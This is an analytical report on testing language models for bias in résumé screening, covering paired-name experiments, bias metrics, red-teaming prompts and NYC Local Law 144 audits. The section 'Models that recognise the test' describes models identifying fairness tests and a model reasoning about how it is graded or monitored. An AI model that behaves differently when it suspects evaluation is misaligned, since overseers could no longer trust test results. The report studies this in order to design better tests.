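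Models may also fail to recognize the group a prompt is meant to signal. In a check on 504 of the versions, models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic ones at least 98.5% of the time, but the white ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison of Black and white applicants may therefore compare a clear signal with almost none. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports a similar problem outside hiring.

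### Models that recognise the test

Many models identify a request as a likely test when it contains four applications that differ only in the applicant's name. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such a set and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers. They also ranked all four applicants as equal every time.

The models also ranked applicants as equal in control sets where only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so equal rankings across groups don't necessarily mean that a model is hiding its preferences. Equal rankings are a reasonable response to identical applications, so they don't show whether a model would treat the groups equally in ordinary use.

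Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by varying the quality of the four applications and rotating the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality. Only 2% of the models' own explanations then described a fairness test. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose the fairness test 70% of the time. They chose it just as often for sets with no racial difference, so the list itself had evidently suggested the answer.

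The concern is likely to grow as models improve. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's testing at release, OpenAI found that on a set of alignment tests, the largest version reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it more often than its predecessor did. It very rarely did so in simulated ordinary use. These were not hiring tests, but they support the same remedy of making a test look like the work the model will do.

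### Averages and noise

An average gap doesn't show how many individual decisions change. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points overall, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs (15%). These figures imply that the change favoured the Black applicant in about 2,180 pairs and the white applicant in about 1,460. If those numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, even though the name would still have changed the model's answer in thousands of pairs.

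Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since a model can also react to a switch between two white names. Researchers can check this by swapping names within a group and subtracting the resulting changes from those between groups. They can also report results for each job, because effects in different jobs can cancel out. If a model adds four points to women's scores for nursing and subtracts four for warehouse work, a developer that tests equal numbers of each will report an average effect of zero, despite the disadvantage to women applying for warehouse work.

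Comparing several groups creates the opposite danger, of finding a gap where none exists. Morla and colleagues had compared the spread of average scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and in an early draft they took this as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected distances are 2.53 and 1.13:

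2.53 ÷ 1.13 = about 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent bias could therefore have been noise. A corrected method, applied to 7,909 decisions by four models, showed a small effect in some of the hiring tests, where white men's names scored lowest. The effect was at most about a third of the standard deviation between repeated runs.

### What developers report

Developers already publish some paired-prompt results, but on different questions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the name of the person using the chatbot. For example, the user introduces themselves as Brian or Ashley, then asks for something such as a fairytale. Another model checks whether the two responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. This test could reveal that the model helps recruiters called Brian and Ashley differently, but not that it scores applicants with those names differently.

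OpenAI used more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, and divided the result by ten to estimate the rate of bias in typical use. That adjustment might be reasonable for general conversation, but it may not hold for a résumé ranker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Mythos 5.1 treated the two sides even-handedly 98.3% of the time, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. To test for demographic bias, Anthropic used questions about stereotypes. One describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text gives enough information to tell. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered all of the questions without enough information and 89.9% of those with it. Its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes.

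These are good scores, but a model can decline to guess who was forgetful and still rate a younger applicant above an older one. Neither card's section on bias includes a hiring test, even though Anthropic's researchers had tested hiring decisions in 2023. Finding out how well such general scores predict unequal treatment in use requires evidence from the uses themselves.

### The part of a validation study it can supply

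A paired-prompt test can't replace any of the three kinds of validity study, because it provides no evidence that high scorers do the job better or that the score reflects the content of the work. A ranker that scored résumés at random would, on average, pass the test, and so would one that scored nurses by the length of their résumés.

An experiment that changes only the applicant's name can rule out one fault, that the score depends partly on the name. Ruling this out adds a little evidence of construct validity. A developer can check for the fault before release and correct the model for every customer. The vendor then needs to repeat the test with its own instruction, including the employer's details, and again whenever it changes models.

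Researchers can use the same method on features other than group membership. The developer could add a two-year career gap to a thousand nurses' résumés, change nothing else, and discover the five-point penalty directly. If 40% of the hospital's female applicants and 10% of its male applicants have such a gap, the penalty lowers women's average score relative to men's by

5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 1.5 points

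The developer can supply the five points, but only the hospital knows how many of its applicants have career gaps.

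## Studies comparing model-level scores with disparities in use

Before trusting a hiring test, a personnel psychologist would ask whether its scores predict job performance. They would likewise ask whether a model-level measure, meaning a fairness score that a developer computes on the model itself, predicts the gap between groups that appears when people use the model.

Researchers can check whether a fairness test predicts disparities in use by running a criterion-related study with models in place of workers. They give each model the test, adapt the model to a task such as detecting hate speech, and measure how much worse it performs for one group than another. Then they correlate the test scores with these gaps. A developer can use the test to choose the fairest of several models for that task if the correlation is close to 1, but not if it is close to zero.

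Some researchers instead correlate results across occupations within one model. A high correlation shows that the test can predict in which jobs the model's disparities will be largest, but not that the test can distinguish a fair model from an unfair one.

### Older models trained for one task at a time

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. They tested fairness with WEAT, which checks, for example, whether male words such as "brother" are closer than female words to career words such as "salary". They raised or lowered the bias in two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, to produce hundreds of trained systems.

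One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. If a nurse treats a farmer because "she" was screaming, a biased program may link "she" to the nurse. WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with gender gaps on this task for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. The other task was detecting hate speech. In English, WEAT scores correlated positively with gaps in the share of hate speech detected when the researchers altered bias by adjusting finished embeddings, but negatively when they altered it by changing the training text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

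Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the pronoun task to show the clearest relationship, because it and WEAT both use common career words. A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), took the words for WEAT directly from each task. The correlations for pronouns were then moderate to high, but those for hate speech were still weak or absent. Even where the correlation was strong, embeddings with a perfect WEAT score of zero had an accuracy gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the pronoun task, which a developer would have missed by treating zero as proof of fairness.

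Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, measured how model-level bias scores correlated with disparities in use across 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For classification tasks, they fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on examples of the task. They also had the text-generating models complete sentences about different groups. The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. One model-level score correlated 0.73 with gaps between racial groups in hate-speech detection but −0.38 with gaps between religious groups on the same task.

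Part of the problem was that the tests and tasks measured different things. CEAT, a version of WEAT for newer models, compares how closely a model associates each group with pleasant and unpleasant words. Because unpleasant words are not necessarily toxic, Cao and colleagues replaced both sets with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments. The table shows each correlation before and after the change.

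| Later task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Writing text without toxicity | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose and none fell. The new words made CEAT worse at predicting a different outcome, racial gaps in the sentiment of the models' writing, where the correlation fell from 0.67 to −0.18. This is good evidence that a fairness test should measure the same kind of bias the developer wants to predict. But matching did not always help much, and only 12 of the models could do the writing task, a sample so small that a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

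A strong correlation can also depend on using the same data for both measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a model-level measure that had correlated strongly with later gender gaps when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025, a correlation of about 0.16) when the model-level measure was calculated on a different dataset. A developer testing before release also has to use a different dataset, because it won't have the data its customers will use.

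*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that model-level measures also often disagree with each other, and that just changing the sentence templates can make results incompatible. In personnel psychology, an unreliable test can't be a good predictor. If two equivalent versions of a fairness test correlate only 0.25 with each other, neither can be expected to correlate more than 0.5 (√0.25) with any later outcome.

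### Prediction without control

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether lowering a model's bias score reduces later disparities. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model correctly recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as those described as "she", so a recruiter who used such a model to find surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

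Before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each pronoun with each occupation. Across 28 occupations, these associations correlated 0.43 with the gaps after fine-tuning. On the second task, flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia, the corresponding correlation across 50 terms for social groups was 0.59. A model-level measure therefore appears to have some predictive value.

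However, when the researchers reduced the model's associations between pronouns and jobs, the later gaps hardly changed. The program still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons. Even a version with no general training before fine-tuning had much the same pattern of gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions.

Steed and colleagues explain that the model's original training text and the biographies contain similar stereotypes, so the bias score partly predicts the gaps without causing them. In their analysis, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in how well the program recognised women relative to men. A reduction in the model's bias as large as the one the correction achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Balancing the number of men's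 and women's biographies did not solve the problem either, probably because they were still worded differently.

Other researchers had more success with early corrections. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned it again for another task without further correction. They report in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the reduction in bias could carry over to the later task. The two results are compatible, because Steed and colleagues altered the model's associations between words, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model to behave differently on a task. A developer should therefore check that a correction reduces disparities in tasks as well as improving the model's score.

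These results are only weak evidence about a résumé ranker built on a current model. The vendor in the earlier example prompts the model but doesn't retrain it, so there is no new training data to outweigh the developer's work. A prompted model might keep more of its original bias than a fine-tuned one, or it might better preserve a fairness correction. The older studies don't show which, though their lessons about mismatched tests don't depend on fine-tuning.

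### Prompted models

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found much higher correlations when they added a prompt without changing the model. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. First they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible answers. Then they asked it the same question in multiple-choice form. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

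In all four main models, the occupational gaps before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. On a separate question-answering task, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. These are some of the best results for any model-level measure, but they come from repeating nearly the same test. They show that much of a model's bias remains when a question is asked in a different format, but not that its answers about pronouns predict how it will score nurses' résumés.

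The correlations also describe the pattern of bias rather than its size. The next table gives the average gap across occupations, ignoring whether it favours men or women.

| Model | Gap measured from probabilities (points) | Gap after a prompt with three examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |

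Llama 3 70B's average gap halved after prompting, although the same occupations still leaned towards men or women. Llama 3 8B had the largest gap before prompting and the second smallest after it. A developer choosing between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by their gaps before prompting would have picked Mistral 7B, which had the larger gap after prompting.

The instruction can make a much bigger difference. Most of the instructions Sivakumar and colleagues tried for reducing bias had little effect on Llama 3 8B, but one method cut the model's average gap from about 28 points to 6. It asked the model to reason about a neutral version of the sentence before seeing the original. The same method left the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon almost unchanged. A developer's score for a model therefore can't predict the gap a vendor will see with an instruction written later.

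*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether stereotypes in eight more recent models predicted the models' decisions. The test used Chilean surnames, some of which Chileans associate with the upper class. Each model guessed the prestige of a person's university from the surname alone, and made a similar guess about secondary school. The model then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Within each comparison, the applicants had identical qualifications but different surnames.

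Most models associated upper-class surnames with high status, but this had little effect on how they scored applicants. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated upper-class surnames 62 points higher than common surnames on a 100-point scale for high status, but its scores for the two groups of applicants were practically equal. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings differed by only 7 points, yet it favored applicants with upper-class surnames the most relative to the spread of its scores, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the stereotype and the difference in decisions was 0.20.

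With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong. Five of the eight models also had differences demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and a narrow range of outcomes weakens any correlation. Abdullah X nevertheless gives a good reason not to treat knowledge of a stereotype as evidence of discrimination. A developer that treated it as evidence might have rejected Gemini 3.6 Flash for a disparity it did not show in these decisions.

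### How a discriminatory system can pass

Correlations measure how well a test works on average. Zollo and colleagues instead looked for particular failures, in four case studies where a commonly used test made a system seem fairer than it was.

In the experiment on résumé summaries, the legal aim was to prevent disparate impact in hiring. The usual test was ROUGE, the overlap score that had barely differed between racial groups. An employer choosing among the five small models would probably have picked Llama-2-7B because it had the highest average score, even though its summaries led to the five-point gap in simulated interviews.

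A summary with a higher ROUGE score could even lead to a worse outcome. One of the other models summarised the same résumé for "John Harris" and "Diego Hernandez". Diego's summary scored higher, 0.42 against 0.33, but only John got an interview. The researchers then compared the summaries' length, tone, and use of words that suggest empathy or reliability. On these measures Gemma-2-2B was fairer than Llama-2-7B, and its interview gap was less than two points. This supports choosing measures that resemble what a recruiter looks for, although five models and a simulated recruiter are not enough to validate them.

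Governments also want developers to find out whether a model can be provoked into abusing a group. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned a form of it called red teaming, in which testers give a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Testers often use another model to write the prompts. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 hostile questions each, and put the questions about women to four chatbots. Across the questions from all seven models, Llama3-8B was the worst of the four chatbots at avoiding offensive answers. But a developer that used only the questions from Mistral-7B would have concluded that it was the fairest.

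This is a reliability problem, as when two forms of a hiring test rank the same applicants differently. Using several sets of attacks would make a developer less likely to choose a misleading one, by accident or on purpose.

A model can also behave differently in a long conversation. In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that testing should match the conditions of use as closely as possible, but developers often test one question at a time. Zollo and colleagues placed up to five exchanges about school mathematics or medicine before a hostile question about gay people. When they asked the hostile question alone, Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B. After the earlier exchanges, Gemma-2-2B consistently did better. The researchers cite Lum and colleagues (2024) among the few to have studied fairness in more complex interactions.

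The remaining case concerned settings that users can change. The 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document, raised the problem of sexualised images of women from certain racial groups. Zollo and colleagues tested for this by asking Stable Diffusion 3 for photos of white, Black, Asian and Latina women while varying the guidance scale, which controls how closely images follow the prompt. At the lowest setting, 3, a program that detects sexual content gave the four groups similar scores. From 7 upwards, it gave images of Latina women much higher scores than the others. A developer who tested only at 3 would have passed a product that some users could make discriminatory by raising the setting.

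Zollo and colleagues set out to illustrate how tests can fail, so their cases don't show how often tests fail. Three of the four cases also concern offensive text or images, which may have little to do with how a model scores applicants. The cases are most useful as a list of what developers could vary, such as who writes the test, what comes before the question, and which settings the customer can change. Karvonen and Marks found a similar weakness in hiring prompts when they added details about the employer.

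### The sample a general claim would need

Tests predicted bias best when they closely resembled the later task. Both measured the same kind of bias, often with the same words or sentences, and in the strongest case nobody retrained the model in between. Under those conditions, a developer can reasonably warn a vendor about a particular bias. Raman and colleagues are right that we have limited knowledge of how a developer's choices affect fairness later, but some of that uncertainty comes from studies that were too small or compared unlike things.

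To show that a test can identify fairer models, researchers need about 29 models if the true correlation between test scores and disparities in use is 0.5, and about 85 if it is 0.3. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 0.05 level, assuming that the models are independent, which related models are not. Cao and colleagues' 19 models included four sizes of GPT-2 and four versions of ALBERT, so they provided less information than 19 unrelated models would have.

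To claim that its test works for a general-purpose model, a developer also needs a sample of uses. If it chooses three uses at random and the test predicts disparities well in all of them, the test could still fail in as many as 63% of other uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the test fails in fewer than 10% of uses, the developer would need it to succeed in all of 29 randomly chosen uses. With 29 models in each use, the developer would have to measure 841 combinations of model and use.

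The studies above each covered two to six later tasks, which the researchers chose because datasets existed or to illustrate a problem. None sampled tasks at random from what customers do with a model. A developer could do this using its own usage records, with suitable privacy protection, but would have to repeat the work as people found new uses.

A claim about résumé ranking alone would be much easier to support. The developer could sample occupations and vendors' instructions, and check whether its own test predicts which rankers penalise women's names or career gaps. It would still need a good measure of the outcome. These researchers all measured later disparities on prepared datasets or in simulations, so even their highest correlations are not direct evidence of which applicants a hospital interviews. To measure that, the developer would need the hospital's records of whom it selected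 from each group.

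## Audits and records of hiring tools in use

The hospital's records show how many women with career gaps applied, how high a score an applicant needed, and whether recruiters followed the ranking or overrode it. No developer can know these facts before release. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish some figures from records like these. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

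### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer in New York City may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these requirements and set out the calculations for the audit in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

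For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The city also doesn't require validation evidence, so a tool that picked applicants at random would get excellent ratios in a large audit.

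Audits under Local Law 144 also leave out age and disability. Chien and colleagues list a case in which the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such an audit might have shown a small gap between men and women, but it would have missed the age limits.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It therefore applies to a hospital that interviews the 20 highest scorers, but not to one whose recruiters weigh the score equally with several other criteria. The output must also be a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. If a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to summarise each résumé in prose, the law may not apply, even if the recruiter relies on the summaries to decide whom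 to call.

### Impact ratios for scores

Many tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate

Suppose eight nurses apply to the hospital and receive these scores:

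- Men: 94, 92, 78, 70
- Women: 88, 86, 76, 72

The median is 82, halfway between the fourth and fifth highest scores. Two of the four men and two of the four women score above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the hospital interviews only the top two candidates, both will be men, and the impact ratio for interviews will be zero.

The same thing can happen in a large sample. In the earlier bell-curve example, the impact ratio fell from 0.82 at a cutoff of 60 to 0.42 at a cutoff of 80. With equal numbers of men and women, the city's formula gives 0.67 whichever cutoff the employer uses. Conveniently, an auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing the cutoff, but the result describes the hospital's interviews accurately only if the hospital interviews about half of its applicants.

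Small groups make the results unstable. In the department's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. If one more Asian woman had scored above the median, it would have been 0.44. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these 12 women make up 7%. The rule doesn't require a significance test or a confidence interval, either of which would show how uncertain a ratio based on 12 people is.

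### What employers posted

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices. Among the 267 employers that had openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse workers.

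These low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

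Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers may publish mainly favourable results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews by Groves and colleagues (2024), in which people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

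This testimony does not include the underlying figures, but the employers' motive is easy to understand. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit that used a published ratio as evidence could cost much more. They also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked about the audit, and may have removed it because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

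Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed also had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law let employers choose favourable data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit can exclude certain time periods as long as the summary discloses it.

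Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Many audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations). If 2.3% of all ratios are low, as in the earlier finding of nine in 386, and they occur at random, about 42% of full audits will contain at least one. None of the low ratios in these audits came from comparing men with women overall, so an employer that checked only sex would have missed them all.

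### Unknown groups and invented applicants

Auditors can't calculate a group's selection rate properly if many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants. In several, it was missing for a large majority of applicants.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. It also screens 40 people whose sex the employer doesn't know, and the number selected from that group is unreported. The published impact ratio is 0.90. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool instead selected all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.21.

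Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The city requires auditors to report how many people are missing from the calculations, but not how many of them the tool selected. Even with that number, the ratio would be very uncertain. If the tool in the example had selected 20 of the 40 missing applicants, the ratio could be 0.93 (if all 40 were women) or 0.64 (if the 20 it selected were men and the 20 it rejected were women).

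If there are too few records of real applicants, an auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of it was nearly worthless. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, which tends to give every group similar scores whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

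Vendors and auditors made broad claims about audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

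### One employer's results in pooled data

Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Combining records helps small employers, whose own figures would be unreliable, but can also hide a disparity.

Suppose the hospital and the warehouse both use the vendor's résumé ranker. The hospital interviews its 20 highest-scoring applicants, and the warehouse rejects only applicants who score below 40.

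| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 14 of 100 (14%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 0.43 |
| Warehouse | 285 of 300 (95%) | 279 of 300 (93%) | 0.98 |
| Pooled | 299 of 400 (75%) | 285 of 400 (71%) | 0.95 |

The hospital could post the pooled ratio of 0.95 on its website. The warehouse selects so many more people than the hospital that its results largely determine the pooled ratio, and a nurse who read the summary could not tell that the hospital's own ratio was 0.43.

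Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose 40 men and 160 women apply to the hospital, which selects 10% of each, and 500 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse, which selects 90% of each. The impact ratio is 1.00 at both, but the pooled selection rates are 84% for men and 41% for women, a ratio of 0.48, because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

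When a tool produces scores, pooling applicants from several employers can hide how it ranks one employer's applicants against each other. If one employer's applicants are 200 nurses who all score above the median of the pooled sample, they all count as successes, so the tool could rank every male nurse above every female nurse without changing the published ratio.

Unlike the Uniform Guidelines, the city's rule doesn't require the other employers to have used the tool in similar circumstances. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the employer's own data an audit contained, and they couldn't identify the jobs in 62% of the audits. They thought reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses, and the law may well allow such sharing.

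A vendor could avoid the problem by giving the auditor each employer's results separately and publishing how many employers had ratios below 0.8, without naming them. It would also need to say which version of the tool each employer used. The audits generally gave no version number, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether changes between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. Version numbers matter even more for a ranker built on a general-purpose model, because the vendor might change the model or its instruction several times between annual audits.

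### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff telephoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and most of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of the 12 calls were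 routed correctly and that there were two real complaints in two years.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any problems. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had already published audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations may be.

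The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because complaints don't reach it and it rarely investigates without one. Applicants often don't know that an employer has screened them with AI, as the Comptroller's office noted in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so they have little reason to complain. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

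Enforcement in New York City may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that Sam Levine, its commissioner for the past ten months, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The main duties had not changed by August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described them as an annual audit, a published summary and notice to candidates. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from the New York framework but requires notices, not audits. Stricter enforcement in New York would produce more audits, but the present rule would still let employers pool their results and omit validation evidence.

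### The applicants nobody hired

The hospital can't tell from selection records alone, even complete ones, whether a tool chose the right people. It also needs to know how well nurses perform, which it can observe only for those it hires.

Suppose the hospital uses the ranker to help hire ten men and five women, and eight of the men and four of the women turn out to be good nurses. The ranker seems equally accurate for both sexes, since 80% of the hires in each group succeed. But suppose 24 of the rejected men and 60 of the rejected women would also have been good nurses. The hospital has then missed 75% of the good male nurses (24 of 32) and 94% of the good female nurses (60 of 64). Its records would show the 80% success rates but neither miss rate.

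If the ranker penalizes career gaps, the hospital will hire few nurses with gaps and collect too little evidence about their performance to challenge the penalty. The hospital could gather that evidence by hiring some nurses at random from among qualified applicants with lower scores, then comparing their medication errors with those of the high scorers. It would have to supervise them as carefully as any other new nurse, and one hospital would probably hire too few to detect a modest difference. Several hospitals could combine their results if they used the same version of the ranker and reported each hospital's figures separately.

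To measure group disparities and validity together, researchers would need each applicant's group, score and outcome, the version of the tool, and the performance of everyone hired, including some low scorers. Existing field research covers parts of this. Some of the studies that Campion reviewed measured later job performance. Bommasani and colleagues examined a vendor's recommendations for real applicants, but not how well people later did the job. A Local Law 144 summary contains only group totals and no performance data.

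## Proposals for assessing fairness across uses

The hospital knows who applied and how well its nurses perform, the vendor controls the instruction, and the developer controls the model. Proposals for assessing a general-purpose model differ mainly on which party should collect which evidence and how much the developer needs before release.

### Disclosure and shared duties

Raman and colleagues divide the work between providers, which make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it internally.

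| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider | Study how decisions made during training affect fairness later, or disclose enough for outsiders to study it |
| Provider | Disclose which companies use the model, and in what fields |
| Deployer | Disclose which social groups the system's users belong to |
| Deployer | Disclose how the system stores people's information and adapts to them |
| Deployer | Disclose what people use the system for, and any changes to the model |
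| Deployer | Evaluate the system before and after release, on real and synthetic data, using both insiders and outsiders |

They also expect providers to fix glaring faults, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive. But they doubt that a provider can remove bias for all uses with a single fix. A model that can't produce racist language, for example, may be useless to researchers searching old property deeds for clauses that barred Black buyers.

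In hiring, disclosing who uses a model lets researchers check whether the same applicants are failing with every vendor that builds on it. Disclosure also makes it harder for a developer and a vendor to blame each other for a penalty that neither has investigated.

The list suits chatbots better than hiring tools. The user of a résumé ranker is a recruiter, so disclosing users' social groups would provide no information about the applicants. The vendor and the hospital would arguably both be deployers, although only the hospital sees how nurses perform. Both problems are easy to fix by extending the duties to cover the people a system assesses and naming the employer separately.

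Raman and colleagues acknowledge that group data can expose vulnerable people to surveillance and that heavy reporting duties could drive out small companies. They suggest reserving sensitive data for auditors and agencies and asking more of large companies than of small ones.

Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, and New York City's experience with published audits supports that view. Their proposal sets no criteria for release, so a developer could publish the five-point penalty for career gaps and sell the model anyway. The disclosure would still help a hospital that read it and had a vendor willing to act on it.

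### Stating the claim before testing it

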